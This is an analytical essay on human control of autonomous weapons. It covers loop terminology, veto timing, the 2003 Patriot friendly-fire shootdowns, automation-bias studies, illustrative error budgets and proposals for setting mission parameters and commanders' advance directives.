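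A drone that only flies from one point to another has a fairly obvious loop, but "agentic" AI, which can take the initiative and change its approach as circumstances change, has no fixed cycle of decisions to call a loop. DiNapoli is right that this makes the label less useful for a whole system. It is less of a problem for a single attack, because we can still ask whether someone can stop the weapon before it hits, however the software arrived at its plan.

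His other objections apply to old machines as well as new ones. The term "in the loop" covers both an operator who understands the situation and one who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. The image of a loop also draws attention away from designers. After the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen navigation system had made their errors more likely. DiNapoli would drop the term and make meaningful human control the standard for targeting.

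An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) called "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" vague and contentious, and proposed "mindful" human control instead, based on deliberate and conscious judgment. "Mindful" describes a desirable state of mind in an operator, but it does not specify when the operator must act or what the operator must be able to stop.

Horowitz prefers the term "human judgment" to "human in the loop". By human judgment he means an informed human decision before the use of force. He thinks "in the loop" suggests continuous supervision, which crews do not have even over many conventional weapons. Pentagon leaders sometimes cite a human-in-the-loop requirement that is not in Directive 3000.09. Horowitz believes this misunderstanding is slowing the adoption of autonomous weapons that the United States will need if it has to fight without reliable communications.

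Horowitz's preferred term can obscure whether a person chose the target, as one of his own examples shows. A commander authorises force, and an operator launches a missile into an area where communications are down. The missile then turns on its seeker, looks for a target and attacks it, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz considers this much the same as firing an AMRAAM, except that the seeker is smarter. Both launches involve human judgment, but the AMRAAM pilot in the *Providence* example had selected the aircraft to attack, whereas Horowitz's missile finds a target for itself.

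The loop terms capture this difference when applied to the selection and attack of a single target. Human Rights Watch defines them by whether the weapon needs a human command and whether an operator can override it, so Horowitz's missile has nobody in or on the loop. The standard of human judgment would allow both that missile and a munition whose operator approves every strike, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to find out which role people have kept.

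Just Security takes a middle position and would keep the Pentagon's categories but update them. One reason is that it is uncertain how broad a "specific target group" can be. Another is that the categories apply to individual weapons, while autonomy may increasingly lie in the software that connects them. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that can plan, test and carry out actions in several steps, and it is unclear where this would fall under the directive. If a program at headquarters assigned each munition a vehicle to attack, each munition would attack only its assigned target and so look semi-autonomous when examined alone, even though no person had selected that target.

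The article also gives a political reason for clearer definitions. Arms companies will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and members of Congress cannot oversee a weapon if they and the Pentagon mean different things by "autonomous". New categories would help only if they record both who selects the target and who can still stop the attack.

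## Oversight only: what a person with a veto can do

A person who can only stop attacks that a machine has started needs five things:

- a live link to the weapon;
- enough time to decide before impact;
- information that does not depend on the machine's own judgment;
- attention at the right moment;
- authority to stop the attack.

The loitering munition over the valley might dive at a lorry carrying long pipes because its software has classed the lorry as an air-defence vehicle. If the enemy is jamming the link, the operator's abort command won't reach the munition. If the dive takes four seconds, the operator may not recognise the pipes until just after the explosion. If the screen shows only a red box labelled "air defence", the operator has no way to check the label. An operator who has watched the software classify forty vehicles correctly may not look closely at the next one. An operator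 who has to phone a superior before aborting will probably not finish the call before the munition hits.

The veto is useless if any of the five conditions is missing. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold at once only 59 per cent of the time. In war the conditions are not independent, because a heavy attack is likely to bring jamming, haste and confusion together.

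### Seconds per target

The time available for a veto depends on the weapon and the target. For example, a battery might defend a base against missiles that fly at 300 metres per second, using radar that detects them 15 kilometres away.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From detection to impact (15,000 m ÷ 300 m/s) | 50 |
| Processing by the radar and computer | −5 |
| Flight of the interceptor | −20 |
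| Left for a decision | 25 |
| Left per target if ten missiles arrive together | 2.5 |

Even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and act on it, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an opinion piece by a former US Navy fighter pilot who became a professor of robotics. If ten missiles must be judged in 25 seconds, that leaves two seconds to check each track. The operator could instead treat ten missiles coming from the same direction as a single raid and make one decision in the 25 seconds, but that would not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had mistaken for one of the ten.

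The operator may not get the full 25 seconds. If the battery fires as soon as it has processed a track, the operator can stop the interceptor only during its 20 seconds of flight, and only if it can receive an abort command.

Some bombs and missiles send back pictures until they hit, which gives a pilot a last chance to redirect them. A former pilot doubts that this is meaningful control, because time pressure and stress make errors likely at that moment. More time would help, but in 2003 a crew that had about a minute to decide on a single target still shot down an allied aircraft.

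### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires interceptors at aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, the operator has an oversight-only role. The system fires unless the operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) is the fullest account of how that role failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

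Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded skies. During the invasion of Iraq, it engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005).

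Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against such missiles. The Patriot crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

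The crew's main independent check was "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. According to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the crew believed they were firing in self-defence and had followed the rules. The British defence ministry also found an IFF failure, but it criticised "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology" who lacked equipment that might have helped them identify the aircraft, The Register (2004) reported. These findings do not establish whether the crew approved the shot or merely failed to stop it.

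After this, commanders wanted a second check before each launch. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer at battalion headquarters who oversaw the batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

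The second look had made an ordinary order dangerous. The tactical director had the authority to prevent a launch, but he either did not know or had forgotten what the software would do once the launchers were ready.

An Army board recommended a reprimand because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and he has never believed that the second crew knew it had engaged an F/A-18. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992 and got nowhere. But the Defense Science Board also put much of the blame on the system and its procedures:

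- IFF had "performed very poorly", which was no surprise after many training exercises.
- Air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The board did not have enough data to establish the exact causes. It also judged Patriot a substantial success against the missiles it was deployed to stop, none of which caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

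Better attention alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. A perfectly alert operator would still have seen a track labelled as a hostile missile and no reliable friendly reply. The tactical director in the second incident was paying attention, but he was mistaken about which mode the batteries were in.

### Experiments on supervisors

Major General Michael Vane, whose command included the Army's air-defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

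Endsley and Kiris had studied a related problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system (a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning) and observed how people coped when it failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much understanding people lost depended strongly on how much of the task they had controlled. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from working out answers to receiving them.

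Choosing a route is very different from air defence, and a person with a veto only has to say "stop", which is much easier than navigating. But knowing when to say it requires the same grasp of the situation, and the oversight-only role is passive by design. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which drew on about four decades of experience and research, likewise reported that people who use automation know less about what is going on and take longer to decide.

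*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of research on oversight, describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of the situation as an autonomous system becomes more reliable, and are less likely to be able to take over when they must.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a separate problem because it can affect even someone who is watching closely. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or enemy, with some distinguishing features hidden. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their own.

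Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent in the middle of the range, and 16 per cent among those with the most. So a little knowledge may make people more inclined to follow a machine. But changing an answer is not always a sign of bias. Many participants had good reason to take advice, because they had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

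Soldiers may behave differently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In many of those trials the advice was correct, so nobody could make this mistake. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

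This result is encouraging for supporters of human oversight, but it doesn't show that a cadet would catch 92 per cent of a weapon's errors. The participants looked at each aircraft and committed to an answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. A person in the oversight-only role usually sees the machine's answer before forming their own, when the machine has already acted on it. The experiment also tested only whether people took a wrong action on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that it could not measure the opposite error, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. A veto fails in this way when the operator does nothing and the strike goes ahead.

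### An error budget

If 2 per cent of a force's 200 engagements are wrong, four attacks will hit the wrong target unless someone stops them.

| | Supervisor catches 30% of errors | Supervisor catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks started | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong attacks stopped | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Wrong attacks carried out | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The better supervisor prevents two more mistakes, which may save two families or two friendly aircraft. But a person who stops many wrong attacks will probably stop some correct ones too. If the better supervisor also vetoes 5 per cent of the 196 correct attacks, or about ten, roughly three out of four vetoes will be mistakes. Commanders who see those results may tell the supervisor to interfere less, even though the vetoes are saving lives.

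In air defence, a mistaken veto can let a missile through. People also sometimes override a machine that is right. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Kahn notes that Navy pilots keep their hands off the F/A-18's control stick during a carrier launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. This is a good reason not to assume that human intervention always helps, but a catapult launch is a narrow, well-understood manoeuvre, whereas a weapon may have to identify something it has never encountered before.

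Because of the automation conundrum, a more accurate weapon can lead to more mistaken attacks. Suppose engineers halve the weapon's error rate from 2 to 1 per cent, and the supervisor, now seeing fewer mistakes, relaxes and catches 30 per cent of them instead of 80. Out of 200 attacks, two are wrong and the supervisor stops an average of 0.6 of them, which leaves 1.4. With the older weapon and the alert supervisor, four were wrong but only 0.8 got through. The better weapon would still reduce mistakes if the supervisor's performance fell only slightly, so an army needs to test the weapon and supervisor together.

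An error rate also depends on what the errors are divided by. In 2003 Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, so an operator should have pressed abort in 18 per cent of them, far more than the 2 per cent in the illustration. Dividing the same two shootdowns by the number of coalition sorties gives about 0.005 per cent, which measures the risk to pilots.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is equally likely to catch every error. In practice, a weapon is most likely to err when its sensor data is misleading, and the supervisor may be relying on the same data.

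### How many weapons one person can watch

How often weapons start attacks matters more than how many are in the air. Suppose each loitering munition starts an attack every ten minutes on average, and the operator needs 30 seconds to check each one. One munition takes up 5 per cent of the operator's time, ten take up half, and 20 take up all of it.

The operator falls behind with well under 20 munitions. With ten munitions starting attacks at random moments, about half the attacks begin while the operator is still checking another. If a dive lasts only 30 seconds, the operator cannot fully check those attacks. A swarm that reaches its targets all at once is even harder to check, no matter how quiet the previous hour was.

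An assurance that one operator can supervise 30 drones means little by itself. The operator may only need to check that none has crashed on the way to a battle, but might be unable to supervise even two over the target. A useful limit would specify how many attacks may be under way at once for each person who can abort them.

### Approval in twenty seconds

In principle, a person who must approve each strike has more control than one who can only veto it. The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, is about whether this was true in practice. Lavender supplies information about suspected combatants but is not itself a weapon, and people decide whether to attack.

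In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had relied heavily on AI-generated target lists and cut short the usual checks. Officers reportedly took about 20 seconds to approve a recommendation and treated the system's output like human analysis. The report also described a list of 37,000 people and an error rate of 10 per cent. All three figures are disputed. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, summarises the report and the army's reply.

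The Israeli army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied that the system was autonomous, said that such tools were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and called the published figures "baseless in fact".

Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required before a strike, which is a matter of the rules of engagement. If so, the most important human decision may have been the earlier one about how much certainty to require.

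If the report was right, the officer's approval was a weaker check than a good veto. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name and sees only what the system has compiled can verify very little. The strike needs the officer's approval, but that matters little if approving has become a habit. An operator who watches a live camera for a minute and can press abort may have more influence, even though the munition has already started its attack.

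If the army was right, analysts used Lavender as one source among several and made their own assessments, so the approval was real. The formal procedure could look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would need records of how long officers spent on each target, what else they consulted, and how often they refused approval.

### Making the veto work better

Training is the most obvious remedy. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley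 no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean for this kind of supervision.

The West Point results are more encouraging, but they do not prove that training works. The cadets had scored higher than the civilians in practice (77 per cent against 52 per cent), took the test three years later, in 2025, and differed from them in many other ways. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences and acknowledge that they cannot show that training was the cause. The curve Horowitz and Kahn found is also a reason to be wary of very short courses, which might give operators just enough knowledge to trust the machine too much.

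Displays could help if they let operators check the machine. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs encourage people to check an answer for themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For the munition, this would mean showing the camera picture before the software's label, or at least next to it.

A display could also state how reliable the software is. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when it was supposedly still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. However, the advice was right or wrong at random whatever the description, so the label gave the cadets no information about accuracy. Soldiers who rely on such labels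 will need them to be true, including in conditions that the testers did not foresee.

Giving each operator fewer weapons follows from the arithmetic above and is probably the surest way to gain time, but it could make boredom worse. An operator with one munition that attacks twice a day has plenty of time for each decision but little to stay alert for. An army could rotate operators more often or insert practice targets, but it would have to test whether either worked.

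The last remedy is to require a person's approval before the system fires. An Army briefing written after the invasion recommended running Patriot manually rather than automatically, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that campaign, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley argues that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

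The Cove proposes a milder delay for AI-recommended strikes, in which a second officer must agree if the risk to civilians exceeds a set level. Each unit would fix a time limit for this in advance. The idea is sensible but untested, and a second officer who looks at the same screen may repeat the first one's mistake.

In air defence, delay can rule out a second shot. In the time budget above, if a battery fires after five seconds, the result is known 20 seconds later, while there is still time to fire again. If it waits the full 25 seconds for a person to decide, it can fire only once. Hawley, despite his criticism, accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation because operators could not keep up.

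The munition over the valley, by contrast, can usually circle for another minute with little disadvantage, unless its target is about to escape or fire. But if there is a minute to spare and the link is working, the army could require the operator to approve the strike instead of relying on a veto.

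## Setting mission parameters: what a commander fixes in advance

An army that cannot rely on its radio links, or has too few people to watch every weapon, has to make its decisions before launch. The officer who sends the loitering munition into the valley has so far chosen a vehicle type, an area, a two-hour period and a strip around the village. Other questions remain, such as what the munition should do if a bus pulls up beside its target, or if it finds nothing in two hours. If the officer does not settle them, the munition will follow whatever defaults its programmers chose.

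### Seven settings for the valley

Suppose the army launches three munitions at 2 p.m. so that its aircraft can fly through the valley soon after 4. The officer needs to fix at least seven settings. The Red Cross would like international law to cover some of them, such as target type, area and duration.

| Setting | What it controls | Choice for the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the munitions may attack | One model of tracked air-defence vehicle; no wheeled vehicles and no people |
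| Area | Where they may attack, and how much traffic they meet | A box of 20 square kilometres that leaves out the village and a one-kilometre strip around it |
| Duration | How out of date the officer's information can become | 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. |
| Number of attacks | How often the same mistake can recur | Three, one for each munition |
| Conditions for holding fire | When a permitted target becomes forbidden | A person or another vehicle within 100 metres, or smoke or haze that hides the surroundings |
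| Link failure | What happens if nobody can recall the munitions | Stop attacking after ten minutes without a signal |
| End of mission | Where an unused warhead comes down | Fly to an empty hillside and self-destruct |

A commander who chooses a target type must also choose how high the software's confidence in a match must be before it attacks. With a stricter threshold, the software mistakes fewer tractors for air-defence vehicles but lets more real ones escape. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study published by the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that the right threshold depends on the situation. It should be high for a planned strike where civilians may be present, but can be lower when troops are about to lose their position.

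The conditions for holding fire depend on what the munition can detect. If its camera cannot pick out a person in the shade of a vehicle, an order to spare people within 100 metres will not protect that person.

In the strictest form of the mission-parameter role, nobody can intervene after launch, but an army may still want a way to call off the whole mission, for example if there is a cease-fire. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018), a student paper by a US Air Force major at the Naval War College, suggests a passive antenna that listens for an abort code. This would avoid a permanent control channel, which an enemy could use to track, jam or hack the weapon. However, silence could mean either that nobody has sent the code or that the enemy is jamming it. With the setting in the table, headquarters instead keeps sending a signal to continue, and the munitions stop attacking when they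 no longer receive it. The enemy can then end the mission by jamming the signal, so the officer has to decide whether that would be worse than a blocked abort code.

Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. Deveraux takes this to mean that the weapon must self-destruct or return to base if it gets no new guidance. A munition that only breaks off is still in the air with a live warhead, so the officer needs the last setting under either reading.

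### Radars, submarines and tanks

Armies have used weapons with preset limits for decades, but the limits have varied widely. The Harpy is limited mostly by target type. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in a sales brochure, *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), which describes how it searches for, identifies and attacks radars. IAI says a crew can launch it without knowing where the radar is.

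The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for United Nations talks, explains why this may be acceptable. A weapon can search for a "signature", a characteristic specific to a military objective, such as a radio frequency that rarely occurs in nature or among civilian objects. A lorry carrying pipes may look like an air-defence vehicle on camera, but it doesn't emit the signals of an air-defence radar. The signature identifies the radar but doesn't show whether it is next to a clinic.

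Public sources are less clear about the Harpy's time limit. In a student monograph, *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), another Air Force major, puts its endurance at over an hour. On its web page *HARPY Anti Radiation Loitering Munition*, the vendor Palladyne AI advertises missions of up to nine hours. The difference matters to the officer who launches it, because in nine hours the front line may move and civilians may flee along a road that was empty at launch.

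The same manufacturer's Harop can also search a designated area for nine hours, but it uses a camera-like sensor, and an operator supervises it and can abort the attack, according to IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025). IAI's product page offers the Mini Harpy, which combines both kinds of sensor and can fly for at least 80 minutes, with either a person in the loop or full autonomy "as an option". The buyer can apparently choose, which suggests that full autonomy is not limited to weapons with very distinctive targets.

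Naval mines have almost the opposite limits. The American Mark 60 CAPTOR, which Deveraux describes, lay on the seabed and listened for submarines. It released a torpedo when it detected one, but ignored surface ships. During the Cold War, it was used to block Soviet submarines from passing through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The people who laid the mine chose its location, but its designers had already fixed the type of target.

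Because mines cannot roam in search of targets, the defence analyst Paul Scharre considers them less autonomous than weapons that can. T. X. Hammes, another writer on future warfare, calls them "essentially autonomous" because they kill without another person deciding to. For the commander who sets the limits, mines differ from loitering munitions mainly in covering a small area for a long time rather than a large area for a short time. A mine can therefore outlast the reason for laying it, while a loitering munition is more likely to encounter something nobody expected.

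Some older artillery shells had narrow limits on both area and time. The US Army's Sense and Destroy Armor shell, which destroyed nearly 50 vehicles in Iraq in 2003, released two submunitions on parachutes. As they fell, they scanned a circle about 150 metres across for vehicles. The box in the valley is more than a thousand times as large as that circle.

A geographic boundary is also a stronger safeguard in some places than in others. The United States gave the example of an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. Because the whole complex is a military objective, the weapon would be comparable to artillery fired at the same land. The valley contains farms and isn't a military objective, so the boundary there limits only where the munitions can make mistakes.

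The paper argued that a machine need not be able to make legal assessments, because people can choose places and target signatures that make even simple automation appropriate. But it conceded that circumstances can change after a commander authorises an attack. If the two sides negotiate a cease-fire in the meantime, even an attack on an authorised target could count as an "unintended engagement".

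The Pentagon once decided that it could not tightly enough limit the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a joint US Air Force and Army weapon designed to search a broad area for mobile ground targets. Developers tested it successfully, but the services never fielded it. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary whom Deveraux quotes, attributes this to fears of unintended engagements, "especially as the search area expanded or the duration of the mission was extended".

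### Why a larger area and a longer mission are riskier

A calculation shows why those fears were reasonable. Suppose the munitions over the valley encounter one civilian vehicle per hour for every square kilometre they search. Over two hours and 20 square kilometres, they would encounter 40. If the software has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for an air-defence vehicle, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent.

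| Area searched | Duration | Civilian vehicles encountered | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km² | 1 hour | 20 | 18% |
| 20 km² | 2 hours | 40 | 33% |
| 40 km² | 2 hours | 80 | 55% |
| 40 km² | 4 hours | 160 | 80% |

The software has the same error rate in every row. An officer who doubles both the area and the time raises the chance of hitting civilians from one in three to four in five. To keep the chance below 5 per cent, the officer could let the munitions encounter at most five civilian vehicles. To stay under the same limit with 40 vehicles, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.13 per cent, or one in 780.

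These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves a good deal out. If the munitions hit three real targets in the first ten minutes, they will have no warheads left to hit a tractor by mistake. Traffic also varies, so an hour at midday may be safer than an hour when farmers are driving home. The limit of three attacks caps the number of mistakes at three, but doesn't make the first one less likely.

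The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to occur together. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of software that, in fog, mistakes every vehicle for a truck. An enemy can cause the same kind of failure deliberately. Devitt imagines a sensor that identifies cardboard cut-outs of wheels as a truck with 95 per cent confidence.

Suppose the munitions' software makes no mistakes in clear air but misidentifies half of all civilian vehicles in haze, and that haze settles on the valley one afternoon in 50. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but the chance of a wrong attack on a given mission falls from 33 per cent to about 2 per cent. On the hazy afternoon, though, the software would misidentify about 20 of the 40 vehicles, and all three munitions might well hit civilians. An army that launched 20 munitions could kill people in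 20 vehicles before anybody noticed.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If the army tried the munition on 30 randomly chosen afternoons, it would have a 55 per cent chance of never encountering haze. An average error rate is therefore not enough for setting parameters. The officer also has to know the conditions in which the software fails, so that the munitions can hold fire in them. Some of these conditions may be undiscovered, so the officer has to limit the number of attacks as well.

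### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes a procedure for making such decisions carefully when machines act too fast for a person to follow, too slowly for a person to stay alert, or in numbers too large to supervise. It is modeled on the advance care directives that patients have been able to write since the 1970s, which state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide for themselves. A commander would similarly sign an "advance control directive" for the period when nobody can intervene.

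Most of the work is done before the commander signs, during what Devitt calls advance control planning. The commander meets with lawyers and with experts in simulation, technology, decision-making and operations. Together they run the mission repeatedly in simulation, changing its speed to suit human attention. They might slow down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. The commander can then examine the machine's choices one by one and adjust what it may do.

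Planners also have to consider what the machine will fail to do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help the people on board, even if doing so reveals its position.

The resulting directive would contain nine kinds of information:

- a description of the machine, including its sensors and vulnerabilities;
- the terrain, weather and other conditions for which it is suitable;
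- the types of mission and the parameters that the commander authorises;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who answers for which behaviour, including what the manufacturer designed and what the commander ordered;
- safety procedures;
- plans for recovering damaged machines;
- the records that the machine must keep for later review.

The seven settings for the valley would all fit under the third item. The other items explain why someone thought these settings were good enough. If the munition hit a bus in haze, investigators could check whether the directive had authorised flights in haze, whether the manufacturer had disclosed the weakness, and who had signed. Devitt adds that commanders are not truly responsible if others withheld relevant facts from them, just as a patient's directive may be invalid if the doctors gave misleading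 information.

During the mission, the machine would compare what its sensors detected with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the authorised response. It would record its actions and transmit the record when communications resumed. The commander who signs the directive would need to know the machine thoroughly, while senior commanders would need a summary of the main decision points.

Devitt acknowledges a serious weakness in the medical comparison. There is "a wealth of evidence" that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and earlier conversations rarely covered what actually happens. Devitt replies that autonomous systems, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions and cannot change their minds about the agreement.

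This reply only partly works. The medical directives failed largely because circumstances changed, and a machine that cannot depart from its instructions can't adapt to change any better than a written directive can. Restricting the machine to a few functions does help, because fewer things can go wrong. The proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks in places with few surprises, such as Devitt's example of a smart torpedo sent to disable a ship. In a valley with farms, a long directive could seem thorough without making the traffic any more predictable.

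Devitt argues only that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification. The chapter does not recommend any particular weapon, specify what the law should require, or report a trial of a directive. Devitt expects armies to build libraries of documents that they can update for each new mission. This would save time, but it might also tempt a busy commander to reissue an old directive with only the date changed.

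### Deveraux's four pillars

The Pentagon has detailed rules for developing autonomous weapons, but Deveraux thinks it has hardly any on when and how to use them. The short Directive 3000.09 uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what a commander should do. To fill the gap, Deveraux proposes something closer to a staff manual, with four "pillars": certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

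*Certification* means the people who plan these missions must have trained for them. A single organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would write the doctrine and oversee the training. Operators would earn a qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions, as the Army's joint fires observers already do.

*Authority* determines who may launch a weapon. Deveraux would let divisions or joint task forces release the most controversial weapons, which operate deep in enemy territory, and let brigades or even battalions release others. Requiring the defence secretary to approve every launch would be easy but would make a tactical weapon nearly useless.

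More controversially, Deveraux wants official policy to affirm that a lawful planning process by certified staff is itself the "appropriate" human judgment the directive requires. This builds on Work's argument in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that a weapon's use meets the standard if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

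The Pentagon could ban some uses outright, such as attacks on people or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. For all other uses, Deveraux proposes a checklist for each mission. Staff would set the flight paths, the attack areas and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also adjust the permitted targets for each phase of the operation and record why an autonomous weapon is needed, for instance because communications are poor or no air support is available.

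Deveraux would rather have the Pentagon forbid certain actions than list the only permitted ones, so that commanders have room to judge. This is reasonable for a policy that covers every theatre of war, but it would be dangerous in a weapon's settings. A munition allowed to attack anything except buses and tractors would be permitted to attack an ambulance that nobody thought to exclude. If it were allowed to attack only one model of air-defence vehicle, the ambulance would be safe unless the software misidentified it.

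*Accountability* means reporting and investigating what goes wrong. Investigators would need technical expertise, and the Pentagon might keep a database of mishaps like the one it uses for aviation safety. A commander would not automatically lose their job over a mistaken attack.

The pillars are sensible, but Deveraux's scenarios show how much civilian safety depends on which targets the commander permits. In one, loitering munitions watch a supply road and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. This rule is easy to program, but it would also allow attacks on an aid convoy or three families fleeing together by car. Deveraux describes the road as one that the enemy must use, but others may use it too. A similar scenario is much safer for civilians because the munitions, which form an "aerial minefield" over a designated area, may attack only armoured or tracked vehicles.

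In another scenario, a swarm of drones protects a unit against enemy aircraft while an operator supervises on a tablet. If the enemy is about to overrun the unit, the commander can free the operator to fight and let the drones continue alone. The human role would then shrink from oversight to setting parameters in advance, at the most confusing moment of the battle, when friendly aircraft may be on their way to help. Deveraux is right that planners should decide beforehand when this change is allowed.

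Accountability is hardest to achieve far from friendly troops. Deveraux accepts that strikes in such places could happen without anyone knowing, and suggests checking afterwards with intelligence and surveillance. But an army that used autonomous weapons because it could not observe an area may still be unable to observe it the next day, so mistakes there could go undiscovered and never be investigated.

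Deveraux goes too far in claiming that people are always in control of autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when to use them, and would even redefine "the loop" so that no weapon could be outside human control. Under that definition, a munition restricted to a small area and a two-hour limit would be under human control, but so would one that an officer launched against any vehicle in the province. The checklist is useful because people can have more or less control over a weapon.

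### The comparison with mission command

Some officers compare setting parameters to mission command, in which a commander gives subordinates the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the execution to them. When something unexpected happens, the subordinates do what they think the commander would want, without asking for approval. "This is precisely how autonomous weapons must function," Heins writes. He thinks an army could learn to trust machines much as it learns to trust soldiers, through training and experience.

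Suppose a lieutenant takes a patrol into a valley to destroy air-defence vehicles so that aircraft can pass. At 3 p.m. the air force cancels the flight. If the lieutenant hears of this, he will know the attacks have lost their purpose and will at least ask whether to go on. Autonomous munitions sent on the same mission have no setting for its purpose, so even if their communications link works, they will continue until somebody remembers to recall them.

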